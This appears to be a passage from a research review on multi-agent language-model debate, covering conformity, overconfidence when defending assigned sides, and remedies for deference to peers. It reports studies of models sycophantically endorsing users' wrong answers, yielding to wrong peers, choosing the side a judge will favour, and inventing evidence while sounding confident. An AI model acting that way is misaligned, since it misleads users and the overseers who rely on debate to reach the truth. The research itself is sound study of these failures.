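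Anonymity also changed which answers agents gave up. On medical questions, removing the labels made a Qwen2.5-32B agent that was right 64.3% less likely to switch to a peer's wrong answer, but made one that was wrong only 14.9% less likely to switch to a peer's right answer. Still, accuracy on the four question sets stayed largely the same for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Agents may have disagreed too rarely to affect accuracy, or their changed answers may seldom have changed the majority answer.

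### Why neutral debate gains nothing on average

Choi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect no gain. In *Debate or Vote*, which uses the same model with equal weights, they proved that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that it can rise or fall from round to round, but its expected value after the next round equals its present value.

Suppose five identical agents each have a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which makes each of them right 60% of the time. Every agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. On average three of the five are right, so the counts become 6 and 4, and the agent's belief in the right answer stays at 60%. If all five happen to be right, the belief rises to 80%, and if none are, it falls to 30%.

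Voting, by contrast, does raise accuracy. In the same model, the majority is right 68.3% of the time if the five agents vote before reading each other's answers, and 66.7% if they exchange answers once and then vote. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average after the exchange, but all five have updated on the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together. The model therefore predicts that debate slightly lowers the accuracy of the vote when agents lean towards the right answer.

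That fits the earlier finding that most of the gain from debate comes from counting several votes. Similarly, when three GPT-4 agents debated on four tests, they never beat their initial vote by more than 0.7 points.

The theorem also holds with unequal weights if all agents draw their answers from the same probabilities. An identical peer is right as often as the agent itself, so trusting it too much does not lower accuracy on average. Choi and colleagues therefore did not expect anonymity to make debate more accurate.

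Experiments by Choi and colleagues may also help explain why Du and colleagues found that debate beat voting. When Choi and colleagues extracted the agents' final answers with the earlier study's method, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The earlier method had marked some correct answers wrong because a program could not find them in the text.

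The direct evidence for the fair-game property is mixed. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed within about a point on medicine, HellaSwag and everyday knowledge, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

These averages also start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, whereas the five debaters averaged 54.0% and 77.4% in the first round listed. Llama-3.1-8B lost 10 and 8 points on the same two tests. On the other five tests, Qwen's average changed by less than two points. Reading other agents' working seems to have lowered the average agent's accuracy on calculation, which a neutral model does not predict.

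### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem requires each agent to be as likely to be right as the average of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents of different ability do not. Suppose a strong agent has a count of 4 for the right answer and 1 against, a weak agent has 2 for and 3 against, and each reads both answers. The strong agent's expected accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, and the weak one's rises from 40% to 46%. The average is still 60%, and Choi and colleagues prove that it stays the same whenever all agents read one another and have the same total count. In this model, reading a weak agent's answer lowers a strong agent's expected accuracy even without any added tendency to agree.

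The condition can also fail if each agent reads only some of the others. In one of the paper's examples, three identical agents are arranged in a line and only the first answers correctly. After one exchange, their beliefs in the right answer are 50%, 40% and 25%, an average of 38%. The middle agent reads all three answers, so its expected belief drifts from 40.0% to 39.4%. A change this small would be hard to detect in a short debate.

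A more important assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. This assumption is least plausible for questions like the knights-and-knaves puzzles, where agents can check a solution step by step. The theorem is best read as describing debates in which arguments don't favour the truth.

To test how much keeping correct answers would help, Choi and colleagues ran debates in which any agent that gave the right answer had to keep it. Over five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose to 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer.

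Two practical rules also beat ordinary debate. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the last round's majority. Under the other, an agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Neither averaged more than about 76%, and both mostly preserved what the vote had already achieved.

### Seeing one's own earlier answer

An agent may also keep an answer simply because it can see that the answer was its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this by asking models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then showed the model advice supposedly from another language model and asked for a final answer. They invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. In half of the trials, they hid the model's first answer by replacing it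 with "xx" in the conversation.

The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see it and in 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, those rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. When its answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, it never changed. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see. Ni and Zou's hidden-answer test gave a similar result for Qwen3.5-4B, but their Llama agents gave in less often when the answer was hidden.

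Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why Gemma tends to keep an answer it can see. Gemma was not merely copying the visible answer, because on the trivial task of saying which of two numbers is even, it changed its own visible answer in 8.8% of trials but changed a wrong answer substituted by the experimenters in 74.5%. A preference for text in the prompt over recalled facts did not explain the behaviour either. When the prompt gave all the latitudes of a set of invented cities, Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when that answer was visible (17.2%) as when it was hidden (33.2%).

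Whether the answer was the model's own mattered more. When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size, showing that answer no longer had an effect. The rates of change were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

Whether Gemma could see its own answer also affected its confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues measured from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. When it received no advice, Gemma was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 if it could see its answer, and almost perfectly calibrated if the answer was hidden.

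These probabilities can differ from the confidence a model states in writing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it.

Gemma overreacted to disagreement despite this attachment to its own answer. If there are two options, the model gives its answer a probability *c*, and an independent adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the odds in favour of the model's answer become *c*(1 − *a*) to (1 − *c*)*a*. The rational response is to keep the answer whenever *c* is greater than *a*. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when its first answer was hidden.

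| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence above which it should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

When the prompt described an adviser as 50% accurate on a two-option question, which is no better than guessing, Gemma still usually switched to the adviser's answer unless it was more than 77% sure of its own. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

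These two errors can offset each other, so an agent that gives too much weight to both its own answer and disagreement can look reasonably balanced. When given opposing advice, Gemma was underconfident in its first answer by 0.30 if that answer was hidden and overconfident by 0.09 if it was visible.

Choi and colleagues' agents mostly moved towards their peers when labels identified the speakers, while Gemma, in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, held on more firmly to an answer it recognised as its own. Choi and colleagues always showed the agent its own response and varied only the label, whereas Kumaran and colleagues removed the answer itself. The debate prompt also told agents to consider the others' opinions and provide an updated response, while Gemma's prompt said only that it could change its answer if it wanted. In the counting model, *w*ₒ rises when the model sees and recognises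 its own answer, *w*ₚ rises when it sees an opposing one, and the wording of the prompt can change which weight is larger.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

In the counting model, an agent repeats the answers it reads roughly in proportion to how often it sees them. Real agents can favor the majority's answer more strongly than that, whatever that answer is. In Hao and colleagues' test with four scripted peers, mistaken agents chose the right answer less than 25% of the time when one peer gave it, and more than 75% of the time when three did.

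Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes such groups with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Let *m* be the balance of opinion on a two-option question, from −1 (everyone chooses the second option) to +1 (everyone chooses the first). The expected balance after the next round is

*m*(next) = tanh[(*λzm* + *h*) / *T*].

Here *λ* is the strength of conformity, *z* is the number of peers each agent reads, *h* is an agent's own preference, and *T* is the randomness in its choices. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. Okawa uses the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, as *T*.

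The critical value of *λz*/*T* is about 1. Suppose that agents have no preference of their own but happen to split 60 to 40, so *m* is 0.2. If *λz*/*T* is 0.5, the next round brings *m* down to 0.10, and the majority fades away. If *λz*/*T* is 2, *m* grows to 0.38, then 0.64, then 0.86, and settles near 0.96, a split of 98 to 2. The change at the critical value is sudden with infinitely many agents, but chance makes it gradual in groups of three to ten.

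Okawa tested eleven models on tasks without a right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I or assigning office duties to a woman's or a man's name. In the groups mapped in detail, low temperatures turned even a weak preference into near-unanimity, and higher temperatures largely prevented this. Letting each agent read fewer peers also weakened the consensus, as the equation predicts.

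However, low temperature can produce unanimity without conformity. If *λ* is zero and *h* is 0.2, the equation gives a balance of 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and 0.96 at a temperature of 0.1, because at the lower temperature each agent almost always picks the option it slightly prefers. Okawa's estimates suggest this happened in some groups. The GPT-4.1 models had negative values of *λ*, so agents tended to move away from their peers' choices, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still became nearly unanimous at low temperatures.

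Changes from round to round are better evidence that agents influence one another. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios. At a temperature of 0.1, a modest initial preference for US companies became a consensus within one or two rounds, although the agents might have shifted the same way if they had reconsidered alone.

The equation also implies that a mixed group should be harder to tip, because its members react at different points. In groups of three, identical agents ended with average balances between −0.7 and +0.5, depending on the model and the preference Okawa induced. Groups of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and +0.2. In the portfolio task, giving the agents slightly different temperatures reduced the bias towards US shares and improved returns.

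## Why does each side of a debate expect to win?

A debater with an assigned side can't show doubt by changing its answer, so researchers ask it how likely it is to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten language models this question in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*. Both sides usually expected to win, and they grew more confident as the debate went on.

### Private bets in a zero-sum game

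The models argued for and against six policy motions in three-round debates. After each speech, the speaker privately bet a number from 0 to 100 on its own victory. In the 60 debates between different models, the average bet rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the last.

These averages show overconfidence even without a judgment of who won. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and average 50%. The opening bets added up to about 146% per debate, and the final bets to about 167%. A strong debater may have good reason to expect to win, but if it wins 70% of its debates, its opponents should bet only 30% on themselves, and the average is still 50%.

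The method is useful because reliable verdicts are hard to get. Prasad and Nguyen also had a jury of AI models pick winners, but the jury was unreliable. Without reliable verdicts, the bets show that the debaters were overconfident as a group, but not which debaters' confidence was least justified.

Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate an identical copy of itself, which removes any difference in skill. In one version they told the debaters that their odds were exactly even.

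| Debate | Average bet after first speech (%) | Average bet after last speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Identical copies | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Identical copies, told the odds are even | 50.0 | 57.1 |

The rise in the last row is small but hard to justify. A debater that starts at 50% can reasonably raise its bet if the debate is going well. Its opponent should then lower its bet by about as much, which would keep the average at 50%.

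In a fourth version, the copies could see each other's bets. Its prompt also stated the 50% odds, so any difference from the copies' private bets could come from either change.

### How often both sides were confident

Prasad and Nguyen give the figure 61.7% for two different results. In the 60 debates between different models, both sides finished above 75% confidence in 37 (61.7%) and above 50% in all 60. They also report that both sides were above 50% in 61.7% of all 240 debates across the four versions. This second figure is too low because it leaves out debates in which one side was above 75% and the other was between 50% and 75%. Including those debates raises it to 87.5%, based on the paper's table.

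Two forecasters with different information can both have good reason to bet above 75% on their own side of a debate, but this can't happen very often. Suppose that bets above 75% are accurate, so that at most a quarter of them lose. In 60 debates there are 120 bets, and if they average 50%, at most 80 of them can be above 75%. At most 20 of those should lose in the long run. Every debate with two such bets produces one loser, so there should be no more than about 20 of these debates, but there were 37.

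People also overestimate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite figures showing that college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Their estimates varied far more than the models' bets, and people more often expected to lose or were nearly sure of winning. The wider spread alone does not show that people predicted the winner better than the models did.

### Belief, role or habit

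A model that bets 73% on winning might actually expect those odds, or it might be betting as part of playing an advocate. It might also be giving a number that models tend to give whenever they are asked how confident they are.

A fixed habit of answering "about 70" does not explain the results well. The average opening bet was 50% when the prompt gave even odds, and Prasad and Nguyen also report opening bets near 50% in a run of four-round debates. The confidence scores models tend to give also vary from study to study. In *The Cost of Consensus*, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the scores were exactly 100. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), which had pairs of models debate questions about cause and effect, the models never gave a score below 60% and seemed to avoid scores from 65% to 80%.

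The level of a bet therefore depends heavily on the prompt and is weak evidence of confidence by itself. The rise in bets during the debate is stronger evidence, but models may report more confidence at each later stage of any task, whatever the opponent has said. A version of the no-peer control could test this by having debaters bet again without reading the opponent's latest speech.

Debates between copies of the same model are the best evidence that the assigned role affects the bets. The model predicted victory for both sides of the same motion, so its bets can't reflect a settled view about which side has the better case. Keeping the bets private removes any reason to bluff the opponent, but the debater still places them in a conversation where its job is to win.

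Models can also be overconfident when they haven't been assigned a side to argue. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) asked six open-weight models how confident they were in each of the four options to MMLU questions, presenting the option either as the model's own earlier response or as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option was presented as the model's own, depending on how confidence was measured. Three of the four options were wrong, so the models were not simply recognising their own good answers.

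An ownership bias of that size could explain much of the gap between 50% and the opening bets, but the tasks are too different to say how much, because confidence that an answer is correct differs from confidence of beating an opponent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace most of the models' poor calibration to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They cite earlier research finding that the reward models used in this training tend to give confident responses higher scores, whether or not the responses are correct.

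The rules of the betting also make the numbers harder to interpret, because they did not reward an honest probability. A simple stake shows the problem. If a debater has a probability *p* of winning, gains its bet *b* when it wins and loses it otherwise, its expected gain is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* = (2*p* − 1)*b*.

A debater with a 55% chance of winning should then bet the full 100. A different rule would reward honesty by setting the penalty at (1 − *b*)² after a win and *b*² after a loss, where *b* is the bet written as a fraction. Under this rule, the same debater would minimize its expected penalty by betting 0.55, which gives 0.2475, compared with 0.45 for betting 1.

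But a badly designed stake can't explain the whole result. Even with the simple stake, a debater should bet only if it thinks it is more likely to win than lose, and the two sides can't both be right about that.

Prasad and Nguyen also compared the bets with the models' private reasoning and sometimes found different degrees of confidence. This is a reason not to treat a bet as a direct report of the reasoning, though the written reasoning may not reveal what the model expects either. Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. A debater with an assigned side is fully committed by design, so it may state high confidence regardless of how good its case is.

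The bets rose less with changes to the prompt, such as asking debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might. This suggests that debaters can find the weaknesses in their case but give them little weight unless prompted to consider them. The models could also have taken the prompt as a hint to give lower numbers.

The evidence suggests that each debater expects to win because it has been assigned a side and treats the arguments as its own, rather than because it holds a stable belief about who will win. A more direct test would give the finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model, without assigning it a side, and ask separately for the probability that each debater won. If the two estimates averaged well above 50%, the overconfidence would come from how the model judges debates. If they averaged 50%, it would come from taking part.

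The side a model is assigned to argue may soon influence what it believes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases after a persuasive exchange, and they shifted most when the persuasion relied on relevant information. Those experiments did not involve bets, but they show that a conversation can change the positions a model reports.

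### Newer models

No study found so far repeats these bets with 2026 models. The nearest result for a recent model comes from a task without an opponent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated its chance at about 62% on average and settled 10.3% of the problems it chose.

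Some of that gap comes from how the problems were chosen. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, picking only the problems with high estimates will include many of the overestimates. The forecasts were still worse than answering 50% every time, which would have given an average squared error of 0.25. Theirs, calculated like the penalty above, was 0.351. The model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to settle, so its estimates contained some information about which problems were easier for it.

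This result makes it unlikely that overconfidence has disappeared from newer models, but it can't show whether they would still become more confident while someone argues against them.

### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Prasad and Nguyen assigned each debater a side of the motion, regardless of the view it would otherwise have taken. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so judged debate should favour honest debaters. If they were right, a model should argue more successfully for a position it already holds.

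In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They put each question to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question on which a model changed its stance when the wording changed, which left 145 of 300. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had to defend their side to the end.

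All four did better when they argued for their own prior view. Belief may make arguments more convincing, but the judge's opinions could also explain this. When both debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, the judge favoured the same position on a question 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. Most models would probably agree on many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. On those questions, a debater arguing for its own view is often also arguing for the judge's, so it can win without arguing any better.

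In a separate comparison, GPT-5-chat assessed arguments that a model had written for and against its own view, without being told which was which. However, it consistently found the arguments against the model's view clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far it applies to AI. It may simply be that a less obviously appealing position needs more support.

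The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the assumption behind judged debate. Honest debaters won more often, but this may be partly because the judge already agreed with them, and GPT-5-chat did not rate their arguments higher.

Letting models choose their own side does not guarantee sincere debate. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as likely to disagree with the models' view, the models often chose the side the judge would prefer. Without that description, they rarely abandoned their own view. Their choice depended on which side seemed likely to win, so it is a poor guide to what they believe.

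Combining this design with Prasad and Nguyen's bets would help separate the effects of a debater's prior view and its role on its confidence. If debaters bet more when they argue for their prior view, some of their confidence comes from that view. If they bet equally high on both sides, the role probably matters more.

### Can token probabilities expose a confident but wrong debater?

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low probabilities might reveal weak reasoning even when the model says it is confident. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Confident Liar*, using debates about how to grade student essays.

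One agent, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores, and another, the Auditor, challenged its argument. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini rated each agent's reasoning and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence or serious contradictions. Keramati and colleagues then checked how well the token probabilities predicted those ratings.

Token probabilities separated the Constructor's flagged responses from its unflagged ones with a score of 0.804, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged response looked less confident than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For the Auditor, the score was only 0.634. The Auditor's token probabilities were also lower through most of its response, perhaps because there are many ways to criticise an argument, so no single next word is obvious.

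Because of that difference, the signal may be weakest in the parts of an assigned-side debate where each debater attacks the other.

Both scores are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever measure of token probability worked best on each set of essays. The study also used only one model to debate and one to judge. More importantly, GPT-5-mini rated the quality of the reasoning, and the published results do not show whether token probabilities identify debaters with wrong answers. Keramati and colleagues propose to test that with mathematics and factual questions. For now, their method can flag some badly argued speeches, but it might miss a debater that argues fluently and coherently for a false answer.

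Token probabilities can also rise during a debate, as stated confidence does. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that models gave their chosen score on a five-point moral scale a higher probability at the end of a debate than before reading any argument, whether or not they had changed their choice. But a model may give its choice a higher probability simply because it has already written that choice several times in the conversation.

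### Giving in while growing more confident

Models that readily adopt their peers' answers in consensus debate become more confident of winning when they have a side to defend. In consensus debate, a model is prompted to update its answer, so an opposing message is a possible reason to change. When it is prompted to defend a side instead, the same message becomes something to rebut, and a good rebuttal can look like progress towards winning.

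A model can also give in and grow more confident in the same debate. The models in *CRAwDAD* were free to change their answers. When they defended an answer against criticism, their confidence did not fall, and when they switched, they often became more confident in the opponent's answer. Even a model that states high confidence may still give up its answer. In 577 cases, the first speaker began with a wrong answer at more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it.

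The models in *CRAwDAD* were more likely to switch when their opponent was more confident, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's scripted peers persuaded less when they claimed to be "absolutely certain". This may be because *CRAwDAD* used real opponents, who may have had better arguments when they were more confident, while the scripted peers claimed certainty without offering a better argument.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable in a consensus debate, because agreement from an independent peer is evidence that an answer is right. The increase should be larger when the answer is right, but Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their agents' confidence rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in debates that ended with a right one. Confidence also rose after an agent had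 switched answers.

Wrong answers may have started at lower confidence and had more room to rise. Even so, confidence after a debate is a poor guide to accuracy. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence but only 0.10 with being right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those given with 60% to 70% confidence. *The Cost of Consensus* found that confidence also became less informative when agents read one another's answers. On the MMLU subjects, Qwen's agents were 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points after debate.

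These results suggest that models are confident in whatever answer they currently have to state or defend, and that their instructions strongly influence which answer that is. This explanation fits the separate studies but still needs a direct test. Researchers could give the same models the same questions and opposing messages, ask half of them for an updated answer and the other half for a rebuttal, and then ask all of them for the probability that their original answer was right.

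## Can a model resist wrong peers and still learn from right ones?

If a prompt can determine whether a model yields or holds firm, telling it to hold firm could reduce conformity, but lower conformity alone would not show that the prompt works. Agents that ignored their peers completely would show no conformity, and their group would do no better than if they had voted without debating.

### Six remedies, tested both ways

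Hussain and Nielbo measured how six remedies changed both resistance and receptivity, using the same four scripted peers as before. Zhu and colleagues had proposed the first two remedies below, Weng and colleagues had proposed the next two, and Hussain and Nielbo added the last two.

- **Devil's Advocate** has one of the four peers disagree with the rest, but gives that peer a wrong answer too.
- **Question Distillation** tells the model to focus on the question and the facts, and to ignore how the other assistants framed their answers.
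- **Empowered Persona** describes the model as "a confident, independent expert" who should not defer to others just because they agree.
- **Reflection** asks the model to reconsider the question carefully on its own merits.
- **Anchored Reconsideration** tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the peers are right.
- **Reasoning-first** asks the model to work through the question step by step before it answers.

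With the first five, the model still had to answer immediately, so it could not write out the careful reconsideration that Reflection called for. The original versions of Reflection and Question Distillation used more turns and might do better.

The table's first row shows resistance and receptivity without any remedy, in per cent. The other rows show the change in percentage points, averaged over the 23 models.

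| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 70.0 | 17.8 | 94.3 |
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
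| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Remedies with greater resistance to wrong peers generally had less receptivity to right ones. On a graph of the two measures, the five immediate-answer remedies and the untreated models lie close to one downward-sloping line, which accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation, depending on the question set. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative for 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two sets. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to escape this trade-off, but it also lies close to the line.

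Whether the added resistance is worth the lost receptivity depends on how often the peers are right. On MMLU, Reflection lowers receptivity by about twice as much as it raises resistance. It therefore improves accuracy only if an agent is right against unanimous wrong peers at least about twice as often as it is wrong against unanimous right ones. In a group of five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, a given agent is the only one wrong on 7.2% of questions (0.3 × 0.7⁴) and the only one right on 0.6% (0.7 × 0.3⁴), so Reflection would make that agent less accurate. Shared errors narrow the gap between these rates, and saboteurs in the group could reverse it.

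### Why new evidence can do what rewording cannot

When a model answers A and its four peers all answer B, it can judge whether they are right only by how sure it is of A. An instruction to favour its own answer applies whether the peers are right or wrong, and gives the model no new information about which is the case.

Adding the two scores gives a rough measure of how selective a model is. If a model kept its answer at random 70% of the time, its resistance would be 70 and its receptivity about 30, for a total of 100. Without a remedy, the MMLU total is 134.5, so the models are already somewhat selective. With the five immediate-answer remedies, the total is between 127.1 and 133.8. Those prompts made the models firmer and, if anything, slightly less selective.

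Reasoning-first raised both scores on MMLU, but by amounts that chance could explain. The gains were clearer on subjects where a model can derive the answer. Resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on those subjects, bringing their total from 133.6 to 150.4. Neither score changed reliably on subjects that depend on recall.

The estimate of the receptivity gain is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo also divided the subjects into these two groups after noticing the pattern. A rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the pattern appeared in each half of the subjects separately. Still, a test on new questions would be more convincing.

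A derivation helps only if the model can complete it. Many GPQA questions have derivable answers, but these models rarely reach them, and a failed derivation is not evidence for any answer. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts that can't be derived. On both sets, reasoning made the models more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to right ones, as the other remedies did.

The gain on derivable subjects may also be weak evidence of learning from peers. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so some could have corrected their errors by working through the question alone. Hussain and Nielbo did not test reasoning without peers, which would have separated the two effects. Soffer and colleagues likewise found that reasoning halved conformity, but they counted only questions the model had first answered correctly, so their figure does not measure how reasoning affects receptivity.

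In the counting model of debate, an agent that only adds up answers gains nothing on average. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read. Suppose an agent has counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and its critique adds two more. If on average 60% of the new counts go to the right answer, the agent's belief in that answer stays at 60%. If 80% do, the belief rises to 7.6/12, or about 63%. The critique therefore helps only if it favours the right answer more than the agent already does. The paper proposes training models in debate to produce such critiques.

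A peer's argument is a less dependable source, since Hao and colleagues found that plausible wrong arguments also persuade. Hussain and Nielbo expect a document search or a program's calculation to work better than reasoning, because the model would not have to produce the evidence itself. They did not test this. When an agent can derive an answer itself, they recommend having it do so before it reads its peers' answers.

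Training may also avoid the trade-off. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) trained models to resist wrong persuasion, to accept right persuasion, or to do both, and tested them on an equal mix of the two. Models trained only to resist became very poor at accepting right answers, and models trained only to accept became worse at resisting wrong ones. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. It also made the performance of a team of Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B depend less on which model spoke first. Perhaps training, unlike an instruction in a prompt, teaches a model to make better use of its own uncertainty.

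### Mixing firm and agreeable agents

Other remedies change the group instead of asking every agent to be firmer. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, wrote eight system prompts for debaters. The prompts range from a "troublemaker", which puts accuracy first even if that means disagreeing, to a "peacemaker", which tries to please the other agents even if that makes it less accurate. The team tried the possible combinations in debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama-3.3-70B, and mixtures of the two.

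Groups of very agreeable agents ("peacemakers") generally did worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with less agreeable "troublemakers", and a mix of the two did best in debates between one Llama and two Qwen agents. But in debates between one Qwen and one Llama agent on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers did best.

The gains were small. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, in per cent.

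| Debaters | Ordinary debate | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 83.62 | 81.98 | 83.87 |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 81.00 | 78.95 | 82.06 |

Even the best combinations did worse than a single Qwen agent, which scored 85.50%. They were the best of 45 and 81 combinations, respectively, and picking the highest of so many scores tends to exaggerate the benefit.

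These were live debates, so agents met both right and wrong peers. The study's main measure of failure counts every debate in which at least one agent started with the right answer but the group did not end up unanimously right. A failure could therefore mean that a right agent gave in or that a wrong one refused to move. Yao and colleagues compare their debates with single agents and with debates without personas, but not with a plain vote.

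### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discussed whether a user's answer to an MMLU question was correct. Each model saw its peers' verdicts, along with labels rating each peer from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The labels were based on how often each peer had endorsed a user's wrong answer in an earlier test on other questions.

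The majority's final verdict was 10.5 points more accurate with the labels than in the same discussion without them. The smallest Llama model improved most, by 22 points. On questions from 15 other subjects, the majority's accuracy rose by 14 points.

But the user's answer was wrong every time, so an agent that always replied "incorrect" would have scored 100%. The labels may have pushed agents towards that reply, because they came with text describing a sycophantic agent as one that had tended to "validate the user's incorrect stance". Randomly assigned labels also generally reduced sycophancy, although by less than the real ones, so some of the effect probably came from the warning.

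Kasprova and colleagues did not test cases where the user was right, in which the same labels could have led agents to dismiss peers who correctly agreed with the user. They also do not report a separate comparison with a plain vote. However, accuracy rose over the rounds with labels and fell without them, which suggests that labelled discussion might have been more accurate than the vote.

### Choosing who reads whom

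Changing what agents read can affect harmful and beneficial flips differently, as happened for one model when Choi and colleagues anonymised the responses. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to choose which peers each agent read in each round. A second program set how randomly each agent chose its words.

Both programs worked from the similarity between the agents' conclusions and between their lines of reasoning, and had no information about which agent was right. During training, the programs received a reward when the group's final answer was correct, so they could learn which patterns of agreement tended to precede a right answer.

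Wu and colleagues compared ordinary debate among three copies of Qwen3-8B with their regulated version. In the table, the middle column gives the percentage of correct minority answers that changed to the wrong majority answer, and the last column gives the percentage of wrong minority answers that changed to the correct majority answer.

| Questions | Gave in to a wrong majority | Learned from a right majority |
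|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3 → 12.5 | 65.2 → 84.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 51.4 → 18.3 | 73.9 → 82.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22.5 → 14.2 | 74.5 → 94.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7 → 18.3 | 79.3 → 86.7 |

Both rates improved on all four sets, which the prompt-only remedies failed to achieve. The rates on the easier sets are probably based on few cases, since a plain vote was already correct on 93% of the GSM8K questions.

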